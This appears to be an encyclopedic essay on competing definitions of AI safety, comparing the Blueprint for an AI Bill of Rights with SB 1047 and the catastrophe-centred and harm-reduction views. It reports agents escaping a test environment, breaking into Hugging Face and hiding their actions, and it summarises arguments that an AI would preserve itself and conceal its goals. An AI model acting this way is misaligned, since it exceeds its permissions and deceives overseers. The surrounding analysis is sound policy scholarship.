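# How AI Safety Should Be Defined, and by Whom

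## What a definition of AI safety decides

AI safety is the field of research and policy concerned with preventing harm from artificial intelligence. People in the field disagree about which harms it covers. Some mean preventing catastrophes, mostly from systems more advanced than today's. Others mean reducing any harm that AI causes, and engineers tend to mean keeping risk at a level that society will tolerate. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the widest of these definitions.

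The disagreement has practical consequences, because the same model can be safe under one definition and unsafe under another. Wang (2024) made this point in *Contesting AI Safety* by comparing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill. The White House published the Blueprint, a set of non-binding principles, in 2022. The state's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it a month later.

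The White House's *Safe and Effective Systems*, the blueprint's chapter on safety, describes a commercial model that hundreds of American hospitals installed to predict which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent study found that the model performed worse than its designer had claimed, and that its false alarms made staff pay less attention to alerts. The model was unsafe by the blueprint's standard, which requires a system to work in the setting where people use it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would not have covered it, because the bill gave developers duties only for models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million, and for expensive adaptations of such models. The harms the bill addressed were mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million, and others of similar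 gravity.

Wang adds that, conversely, a model that follows the blueprint could still cause a disaster. A company might test a customer-service chatbot thoroughly for its job and never notice that it will also explain how to attack a power grid. This half of the comparison is weaker. Wang describes the blueprint as addressing risk under standard operating conditions, but the White House also told developers to look for risks from purposeful misuse, and gave the example of stalkers who used a lost-item tracker to follow their victims.

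The two documents differ on five questions that any definition of AI safety has to settle.

| Question | Blueprint (2022) | SB 1047 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count? | Dangers to people's safety, and meaningful effects on their rights, opportunities or access | Grave harms to public safety and security |
| How severe must they be? | No minimum; more effort where the impact is higher | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage, or something comparable |
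| By what route do they arise? | Malfunction, unintended use, deliberate misuse | Weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes by a model acting with little supervision |
| When? | Now; the examples had already happened | Mainly through "future development" of AI |
| What does the assessor judge? | A system in its place of use | A model, selected by the computing power and cost of its training |

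### Harm, hazard and risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, is a common reference for it. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

A chatbot that can explain how to make a nerve agent is a hazard. The risk depends on how many people would ask, whether the explanation is correct, what else they would need, and how many people they could hurt. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a language model whose answers favour some groups of people over others. The biased answers are the hazard. The assessor gives separate ratings for how bad the consequences could be, up to discrimination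 or incitement that injures several people, and how likely they are.

Engineers' definition of harm does not obviously cover a decline in public debate or unequal treatment that injures nobody. Writers on AI have therefore broadened it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) adds any "negative social development" that damages people, property or the environment, so that the term will cover the large-scale risks in the EU's AI Act. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment by experts from many countries, includes social disruption among the harms that a hazard may cause. In this broader sense, harm is damage to people, property, the environment or society. Definitions of safety differ in which of these kinds of damage they count.

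ISO and the IEC are standards bodies, which publish agreed terms, measurements and practices, usually without any power to enforce them. A guide like the one above needs the approval of at least 75% of the national members that vote on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also a standards body. A regulator, by contrast, has legal authority to impose requirements and penalise those who ignore them. Regulators often adopt standards bodies' texts, as ANSI, the American member of ISO, points out, so a definition from a voluntary guide can become law.

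### The choices inside a definition

Which harms should count depends partly on who decides. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the documents in which developers argue that a system is safe, raises the question of which harms count for any regulator who would have to judge such a document. Safety engineers have traditionally considered physical and environmental harm, and increasingly some psychological harm. Some writers on advanced AI want these documents to address catastrophic harm. The paper's counterexample is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which could damage someone's mental health without endangering anyone else.

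The severity assigned to a risk depends on what one counts. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) separates the chance that a given interaction with an AI system causes harm from the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during a year. Suppose each conversation with a chatbot has an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and people hold ten million conversations with it in a year. The chance of at least one dangerous answer during the year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, which is above 99.99%, and the expected number of such answers is ten. Assessors may therefore disagree about whether the product is low-risk, depending on whether they consider a single conversation or a full year of use.

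Definitions of AI safety can agree on a harm but differ on which causes of it count as safety problems. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm, so a criminal using a model to write malicious software is a security matter. Other definitions include deliberate misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which come from wide use across society. Its examples of wide use include AI companion apps, which have tens of millions of users. A small share of these users show signs of growing loneliness, which can happen without any single conversation going wrong.

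When people misuse a model, it also matters how much uplift the model gave them, meaning how much it improved their ability to do harm compared with the other tools available. Californian legislators tried two ways of writing uplift into law. Under an earlier version of SB 1047, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, a capability was hazardous if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The version that passed instead excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The two tests can give different results when a model assembles scattered public facts into a workable plan, because the plan makes an attack much easier although every fact in it was already available.

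A model can also cause harm by its own action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence from before December 2025, described loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and judged that current systems were not capable of it. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that in the summer of 2026 agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment, reached the internet, broke into the systems of the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. This probably falls short of loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* describes it, but it is still harm caused by the model's own action.

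Timing causes the most confusion, because people often contrast "near-term" harms with "catastrophic" ones, although the first term describes when a harm arrives and the second how large it is. A biased hiring tool does limited damage now, and a superintelligent system that escapes human control would do enormous damage later, but cyberattacks and weapons show that a danger can be both present and potentially catastrophic. The 2026 report found that criminals and attackers with links to states were already using general-purpose AI in their operations, and that an AI agent in one competition had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. None of this proves that a catastrophe is close, since attackers may still lack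 materials and defenders use AI too, but someone who wants to work only on present dangers has no reason to leave these out.

The last choice is whether to judge a model, a product that a company builds on it, or the whole setting in which people use the product. SB 1047 covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and identified them by computing power and cost. In his veto message, California's governor, Gavin Newsom (2024), objected that the bill took no account of whether a system made critical decisions or worked in a high-risk environment. It would have applied strict rules to even the most basic functions of a large model, he wrote, while a smaller specialised model might prove just as dangerous. His objection is a good one for the sepsis model, whose failures depended on the hospital ward, but less convincing for help with weapons. A model that can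 give such help can do so through a homework app as well as a laboratory tool, and often only its developer can test for this ability before release.

### How the phrase came into use

Worries about machines escaping control are much older than the term "AI safety". Wang traces them to a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics. Around 2015, researchers who feared that AI could cause human extinction adopted the term. It also covered everyday engineering problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and this probably made the extinction worry easier for other computer scientists to accept.

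Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out a technical research agenda for AI safety in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It covered accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is the faster way through the room, or switch off its own vision so that it no longer finds any mess. They set no threshold of severity, and thought accidents could be discussed without invoking superintelligent machines. They were strict about how the harm came about, though, and treated privacy, security and fairness as a different class of problem, while supporting work on them. An accident in their sense must also be something the designer did not expect, so a tracking app that its designer built for stalkers involves no accident when it works as planned, however much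 harm it does. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the original problems with real deployments to look for what such a framework leaves out.

Research on fairness, accountability and the social effects of algorithms developed separately from AI safety, under the name of AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two fields are. They used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 609 of the papers matched keywords from both lists. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same category. However, about half of these authors had matches on both lists somewhere in their work, which is a sign of contact between the fields. The results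 depend on how the researchers sorted the keywords, which is a decision about what safety means.

The phrase "AI safety" reached governments in 2023, when Britain held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Beforehand, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, warned that the term was not established and asked ministers to define it broadly. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduction acknowledged that there was no universally agreed definition and proposed a broad one, the "prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, economic or of another kind. The agenda was much narrower, concentrating on misuse and loss of control in frontier AI and leaving bias, misinformation and mass automation to other national and international processes. According to the chair's statement from the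 UK Government, participants also talked at length about AI's wider effects on society.

Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) reported that by June 2024 the term's meaning depended on who used it. McQue's guide for the American broadcaster NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), describes a range of competing voices, which do not fall neatly into two camps. British usage is still unsettled in late 2026. Rough repeats the government's broad wording from 2023 and calls AI safety an emerging concept, with disagreement over what the risks are and how likely they are. Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded to test advanced models, was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to make regulations on AI safety, particularly to address illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used the power by October.

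### What turns on the choice

Wang argues that a phrase as loose as "AI safety" survives because it is a "boundary object", which lets different communities cooperate on a rough common understanding while each keeps its own precise meaning. Wang's example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It placed civil rights, disruption to jobs, biosecurity and the monitoring of foreign model training under one heading, and people with quite different concerns could support it. This looseness is useful for a declaration or a summit, but not when someone has to allocate a grant, design a test or decide whether a company has broken the law.

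The oldest dispute of this kind is over research money. Critics of catastrophe-centred work say that it draws funding, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Those on the other side complain that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller present both arguments without taking a side. Their evidence could not settle the dispute, because it covers co-authorship but not competition for grants.

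A developer's tests depend heavily on the definition of safety it follows, and careful testing under one definition can reveal nothing about the risks covered by another. A developer following White House advice would test a system under conditions like those of its real use, compare it with the human procedure it replaces, and report error rates for different demographic groups. A developer complying with SB 1047 would have tested whether a model could cause or materially enable mass casualties or comparable damage, including after someone else had modified it.

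A definition draws the clearest line when it determines who has legal duties. A bill in the California Legislature would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, to write and follow a safety protocol, to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General. None of these duties would have applied to the maker of the sepsis model.

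The definition also affects who is consulted. The White House wanted developers to involve the communities that a system would affect, early and directly. The UK Government limited its summit to around 100 participants, though it held other events for a wider public. In a speech in London on the day the summit opened, the American vice president, Kamala Harris, asked whether it is not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes. Wang interprets this as a question about whose safety is at issue. Human extinction would affect everybody, but a hiring or welfare system that discriminates harms particular groups of people, who may know about failures that the developer has never seen.

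## Safety as the prevention of catastrophe

The catastrophic definition treats AI safety as the prevention of very large harms, mainly from advanced systems. In its strong form, only those harms count, so work on a biased hiring tool belongs to another field. In its weak form, smaller harms also count, but catastrophes take priority. Most arguments for the definition support the weak form much better than the strong one.

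*What Is AI Safety?* collects statements of both forms. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), some of them well-known AI researchers, describe the problem of AI safety as being that very advanced systems "may threaten the survival of the human species" or permanently disempower it. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the AI safety research community and found its members generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". Both descriptions mention only the largest harms, though neither explicitly excludes smaller ones from the field. Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) come closer to the weak form, defining machine learning safety as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks are improbable but very severe.

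The best-known weak statement dates from May 2023, when leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a sentence calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (quoted in Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, similarly called the replacement of humans by smarter machines "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination" (quoted in Häggström, 2024, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*). He added that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention. Häggström, a mathematician who sympathises with AI safety, says the field is characterised mainly by its focus on existential risk. He assigns bias, deepfakes, privacy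 and energy use to AI ethics.

Writers do not always make clear how large a catastrophe has to be. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that writers on both sides of the debate use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) describes an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", for example through extinction. An epidemic that killed five million people would not meet this definition, but the companies that warn of catastrophe usually include events of that size. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warns of casualties "potentially in the millions or more". Anthropic's policy framework lists biological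 misuse, cyberattack, loss of control and automated AI research as catastrophic threats, according to *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between* (Parra-Orlandoni, 2026).

Some people who want a term for extinction risk alone no longer rely on "AI safety". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has long worked on existential risk, uses "AI existential safety", as do Burden and colleagues (2023) in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. The AI researcher David Krueger recalls in *Alignment and Safety Part One* that people popularised this phrase to fight the dilution of "AI safety".

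### The size of the stakes

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, states the argument from stakes as a rule of risk management: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas, Price notes that institutions already set their standards of proof by how much harm a mistake would do. An emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks so that it misses as few as possible, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price argues that if wrongly dismissing a danger from AI could kill billions of people, the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to dismiss it.

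To judge how much risk of catastrophe from AI is acceptable, Price starts with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the real figure at about 1 in 100 launches. AI that threatens the species should be much safer than either, so Price turns to commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and offers this rate as "a very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk. But airlines make millions of flights a year, and it is unclear what the equivalent of one flight would be for AI, whether a single model, a year of use, or the whole technology.

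One objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that such a rule would let anyone block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price accepts this in general but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because experts' probability estimates are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent saw a 5% chance that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as human extinction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports Hubinger's estimate but is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

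These figures are judgements based mostly on a chain of reasoning. Häggström gives the usual version. People could build machines far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, and may do so fairly soon. Almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, so such a machine need not care about human welfare. Whatever its goal, it would have reasons to preserve itself, gather resources and hide its intentions until it was strong enough. Häggström says this is not literally proven, but that ignoring it would be foolish.

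Critics reply that people would have several opportunities to stop. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one", and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, who asked in 2016 whether humans would not notice the danger and turn the computers off. (Schmidt has since become more worried, chiefly about malicious use.) Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later opportunities would help much, because a system that greatly exceeds humans at planning and persuasion could probably get resources without permission and anticipate attempts to shut it down. Much of the disagreement about probability comes from this issue, since someone who expects control to fail gradually and visibly will estimate a much lower probability of catastrophe than someone who expects a capable system to conceal the failure.

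### An example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows the role of probability. Suppose that misuse of AI could cause an epidemic that would kill 4 million people, and that faulty AI tools in hospitals kill 400 people every year. The expected yearly deaths from the epidemic are its yearly probability multiplied by 4 million.

| Yearly probability of the epidemic | Expected deaths a year from the epidemic | Deaths a year from the hospital tools | Larger expected harm |
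|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 400 | Epidemic |
| 1 in 10,000 | 400 | 400 | Equal |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40 | 400 | Hospital tools |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 | 400 | Hospital tools |

The ranking reverses at a probability of 1 in 10,000. It would reverse at 1 in 20 million for an event that killed all 8 billion people alive, even without counting future generations. Hubinger's estimate works out to roughly 1% a year, and at that probability extinction would far outrank the hospital deaths.

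However, the next grant should not automatically go to the problem with the larger expected harm. Suppose the same sum could either reduce the probability of the epidemic by a hundredth of its value or prevent a quarter of the hospital deaths. If the epidemic's yearly probability were 1 in 1,000, spending the money on it would prevent 40 expected deaths a year, while spending it on hospitals would prevent 100, even though the epidemic's expected toll is ten times as high. Spending on the epidemic would prevent more expected deaths only if its yearly probability were above 1 in 400.

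Calculations like these can justify a priority, and a very strong one with the probabilities that some researchers give, but they are no reason to exclude the hospital deaths from safety. The hospital tools kill 400 people a year in every row of the table, and the comparison makes sense only because it counts both kinds of death as harm from AI. A funder who lowered the probability of the epidemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 might well move money, but would have no reason to change what the word "safety" covers. Price does not exclude short-term risks from safety either. He wants one community to work on both short-term and long-term risks, partly because decisions about AI now may constrain later ones.

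### Neglect by markets and courts

Catastrophic risks arguably need a special field because companies and courts don't already deal with them adequately. A hospital can stop paying for a sepsis model it finds unreliable, and a patient injured by a product can sue, so developers have some reason to prevent harm on this scale. But no company could pay compensation for millions of deaths, so the threat of a lawsuit is far weaker than the harm would warrant, and after an extinction nobody could sue. Trial and error fails too, because if superintelligent AI does pose an existential risk, Swoboda and colleagues note, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly.

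The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, warns that competition could push companies to rush development and hand control to AI systems. Among other measures, it recommends holding developers liable for the harm they cause, so it evidently thinks courts could do more than they do now.

Price adds that NASA at least had people whose job was to weigh the engineers' warning about *Challenger*, even though they got it wrong, whereas in 2024 AI had no institutions able to do that job. There has been some progress since. The British institute studies how people could use AI for chemical and biological weapons and for cyberattacks. The American one, now called CAISSI (formerly the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), evaluates similar dangers. But its agreements with developers are voluntary, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement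 from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* of June 2025. An evaluator with only a voluntary agreement cannot make a company postpone a release the way NASA could postpone a launch.

The argument from neglect is a good reason to give catastrophes extra public attention, but it does not cleanly separate them from other harms, because markets and courts neglect some of those too. For example, a job applicant whom an algorithm rejects unfairly may never learn that an algorithm was involved, and so may never sue.

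### Specialised expertise

In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, an article for the news site Semafor, Reed Albergotti (2024) argued for a narrow meaning on practical grounds. He compared AI safety with the work of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that protects workers from physical harm. He asked readers to imagine that OSHA also had to prevent workplace discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs, check the safety of every product a business makes, and cut the business's carbon emissions. No agency or profession could do all of that. By the same reasoning, the people who try to stop criminals from making bioweapons with AI should probably not also be responsible for the ethnic diversity of generated images.

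Two of the people he interviewed wanted more specific names for these concerns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, wanted one name for "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for making banks' AI systems lend fairly, because the two problems need different thinking. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, advised people to name the concern they have, such as deepfakes.

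The comparison with OSHA is a good argument for dividing the work, but a poor one for a definition based on catastrophe. OSHA's remit depends on the kind of harm and where it happens, with no minimum number of deaths, so it covers a fall from a ladder as well as an explosion. Product safety, Albergotti's example of something outside OSHA's remit, is still a form of safety, and a different American agency handles it. Catastrophic risks also require different kinds of expertise. Testing whether a model helps someone grow a pathogen takes biologists, and testing whether it can break into a power company's network takes security specialists, who may have more in common with people investigating ordinary online fraud than with biologists.

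Britain has divided the work roughly as Albergotti suggests. When it renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks. A written statement to the UK Parliament said that the institute's department deals with bias through other programmes, including a Fairness Innovation Challenge. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that the narrower approach risked leaving out a whole range of harms to people and society. A division of labour protects people only if the other bodies exist and have the means to do their share. The institute's new remit also extends beyond catastrophes that could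 kill millions of people to serious crimes such as fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

### The political cost of a broad term

Albergotti also worried that a broad term exposes work on weapons to "toxic political discourse". He was writing shortly after Google's Gemini model had depicted America's founding fathers as Black. An attendee at a meeting of a White House advisory committee told him that the broad definition lumps the nonpolitical issue of bioweapons together with content moderation, which is inherently political. Conservatives might then see all AI safety as "woke AI". Yudkowsky guessed that people who work on AI bias were broadening the term to kill efforts to prevent extinction, but he offered no evidence for this in the article.

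Part of Albergotti's prediction came true within about a year. Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reported in March 2025 that NIST had told scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. In June, the Commerce Department took "safety" out of the institute's name. In July, President Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy chatbots with "ideological agendas", which under the order included diversity, equity and inclusion (Michigan Public, 2025). Krueger thinks the administration and technology companies used the association with "wokeness" to dismiss widely held concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction, though he is not sure how well it worked.

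The weapons work survived the renaming. In its announcement, the Commerce Department told the renamed centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name with bipartisan support. Weapons testing may be popular enough to survive an unpopular label, or it may have survived because the government could separate it from the institute's other work. It is also hard to know whether a narrower term would have fared better, since the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained of regulation as well as censorship.

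A definition that covers only catastrophe also has political drawbacks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Some of them work for advocacy organisations and so have a professional interest in which messages succeed. But if they are right, a field that stopped addressing nearer harms would lose much of its public support for dealing with distant ones.

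### Nelson's reply

Albergotti's article includes a reply from Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study who led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Nelson said the term had been broad from the start. Academic researchers first set out the problem of safe algorithmic systems, and "trust and safety" teams at technology companies built on their work. In her account, the UK's AI Safety Institute changed the meaning by trying to narrow it to technical issues with future advanced systems. She said American policy had kept the broad meaning, and cited Vice President Harris's speech at the time of the Bletchley summit. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, quotes Harris calling for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities.

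Both histories are too simple. Albergotti wrote that for most of the previous decade a small group worried about catastrophe had used the term colloquially. But around 2015 that group gave the term a broad meaning, and Krueger, who belongs to the group, sees this as an effort to gain legitimacy. So the term was broad early on, as Nelson says, but it covered engineering accidents rather than fairness. Nelson's description of the British institute also needs qualifying. According to the Independent, Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded it, said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, maintained in 2025 that it had focused on security from the start.

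None of this can settle what the term ought to mean, since people can change a word's meaning if a different one would be more useful. Nelson's reply is more useful on politics. The examples in Harris's speech were young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers, and Nelson pointed out that addressing these has some support in both parties. Albergotti's argument assumes that disputes over diversity in generated images are typical of present harms. If Nelson is right about the others, the political damage comes from a few contested subjects and has little to do with the size of the harm.

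### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

The editors of *Nature* raised this common objection in 2023, when they told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the objection as the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future instead of the present.

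They find little support for any of the four. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed the one about catastrophe, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. They admit some trade-offs. For example, a developer concerned about bias might spend its effort cleaning training data, which might do nothing to reduce an existential risk. Their evidence on legislation is thin, consisting mainly of one state's bills and one executive order, and one co-author works for the Future of Life Institute.

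Attention to one problem can also increase attention to related problems. Häggström notes that if the attention and resources available for AI's social effects are fixed, AI ethics must lose whatever AI safety gains, but that publicity about extinction could increase the total. He cites a study by Grunewald, which found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during 2023, after two open letters had put existential risk in the news. Too much else happened that year to say what caused the increase.

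Hoes and Gilardi tested the objection in 2024 with three online survey experiments, registering their hypotheses in advance. The 10,800 participants were all American except for 1,500 Britons, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender. Each treatment group read five headlines with short opening texts, which were all about existential risks, all about immediate harms, or all about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be, though not every experiment included all three questions.

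The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risks, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause such outcomes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose slightly, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third study was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. These ratings should have fallen if the distraction objection were right about individuals. People also rated immediate harms higher than existential ones for capability and likelihood, and about the same for impact.

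One result in the second study did point towards distraction. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance after correction. The larger third study found a small, non-significant change in the other direction. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* took their paper as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", a stronger conclusion than the data support.

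The experiments measured how concerned people were after reading a handful of headlines. The critics are mostly complaining about how funders divide their grants, what legislators put in bills and how regulators spend their time, which the experiments did not measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, makes the same distinction. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. The British institute is a possible example, because it stopped focusing on bias while the public may have remained as concerned about it as before. But talk of extinction is hard to blame for that decision, because the government's announcement referred to national security and crime, and paired bias with freedom of speech.

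## Safety as the reduction of every harm from AI

The harm-reduction definition counts all work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as AI safety, whether the harm is human extinction or an unfair refusal of a loan. Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend this definition in *What Is AI Safety?* and call it the Safety Conception. They argue that many safety researchers endorse it without following it, and that the field would be more coherent and prevent more harm if they followed it. Their argument about coherence is fairly strong, but their argument about preventing harm depends on a broad field choosing well between very different projects.

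### What the definition covers

On this definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". The harm can be of any severity, can come from an accident, criminal use or ordinary use, and can happen now or in fifty years. Because the definition covers development, it includes harm that occurs before anyone uses a system, such as environmental damage from training a model or the mistreatment of workers who process its data. The harm must come from AI, so using AI to discover an antibiotic isn't safety research in this sense, even though it might save many lives.

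Under this definition, AI safety research covers the sepsis model, the tracker that stalkers misused, loneliness among users of companion apps and the break-in at Hugging Face, as well as AI help with biological weapons. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also include misinformation, invasions of privacy and the use of artists' work as training data without their consent.

The harm-reduction definition classifies research projects rather than AI systems. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and SB 1047 each gave developers criteria to test a system against, though the criteria were very different. The harm-reduction definition sets no level of harm at which a system becomes unsafe, so a hospital could not use it to decide whether to switch off its sepsis model. A regulator who adopted it would need a separate rule for deciding which systems are unsafe.

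### What the definition leaves out

If every harm counts, the definition may look empty, since almost any complaint about AI involves some harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer this charge by listing research that falls outside safety:

- work on power and legitimacy, such as who is entitled to govern people by means of an algorithm
- work on transparency as something valuable in itself, including explanations that help people understand and challenge a decision against them
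- work on accountability whose main goal is justice for people whom AI has already harmed
- more optimistic work on human flourishing, such as how technology could allow new forms of political representation.

They add that safety research usually assumes that a certain outcome is harmful and that someone with enough information could measure whether it has happened. Research that questions either assumption, such as the debate over whether anyone can measure fairness in AI, often falls outside the field.

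Defining safety as the reduction of every harm from AI still excludes some research on AI, so the objection that the definition is empty fails. Suppose a welfare office starts using an algorithm to decide who receives benefits. A study of how often the algorithm wrongly refuses people is safety research, but a study of whether the office had the authority to hand these decisions to an algorithm is about legitimacy, and that issue would remain even if the algorithm never made a mistake.

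The boundary is still blurred. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count research on private concentrations of power as part of safety, but place questions about power and legitimacy outside it. This can be consistent, because a researcher can study the damage that concentrated power does without asking who is entitled to hold it. But someone who thinks that being governed without consent is itself a harm would count many questions about legitimacy as part of safety too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't define harm, so the size of the field depends on what counts as one. They also accept that one project can belong to several fields, which makes the exact boundary less important.

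### The concept people profess and the one they use

The argument relies on the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are applying, and its operative concept, which determines how they actually apply a word. For example, a company's managers might believe they promote people on merit, while in practice they promote whoever stays latest at the office.

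Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the manifest concept of AI safety is close to their own. Wikipedia's article, for example, defined the field as preventing "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences" of AI. The operative concept is narrower, because researchers often treat work on bias, misinformation or privacy as marginal to safety or outside it. The same article also described the field as particularly concerned with existential risk. In a 2022 guide to the field, the researcher Sam Bowman used "AI safety" interchangeably with "AGI safety", which concerns future systems with general intelligence, though he acknowledged that the phrase could mean other things.

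Examples like these show that some influential people use the term narrowly, but not how many do. Several also describe what the field prioritizes rather than what it includes. For example, an article can describe the field as particularly concerned with extinction without excluding bias from it.

### What unites the field

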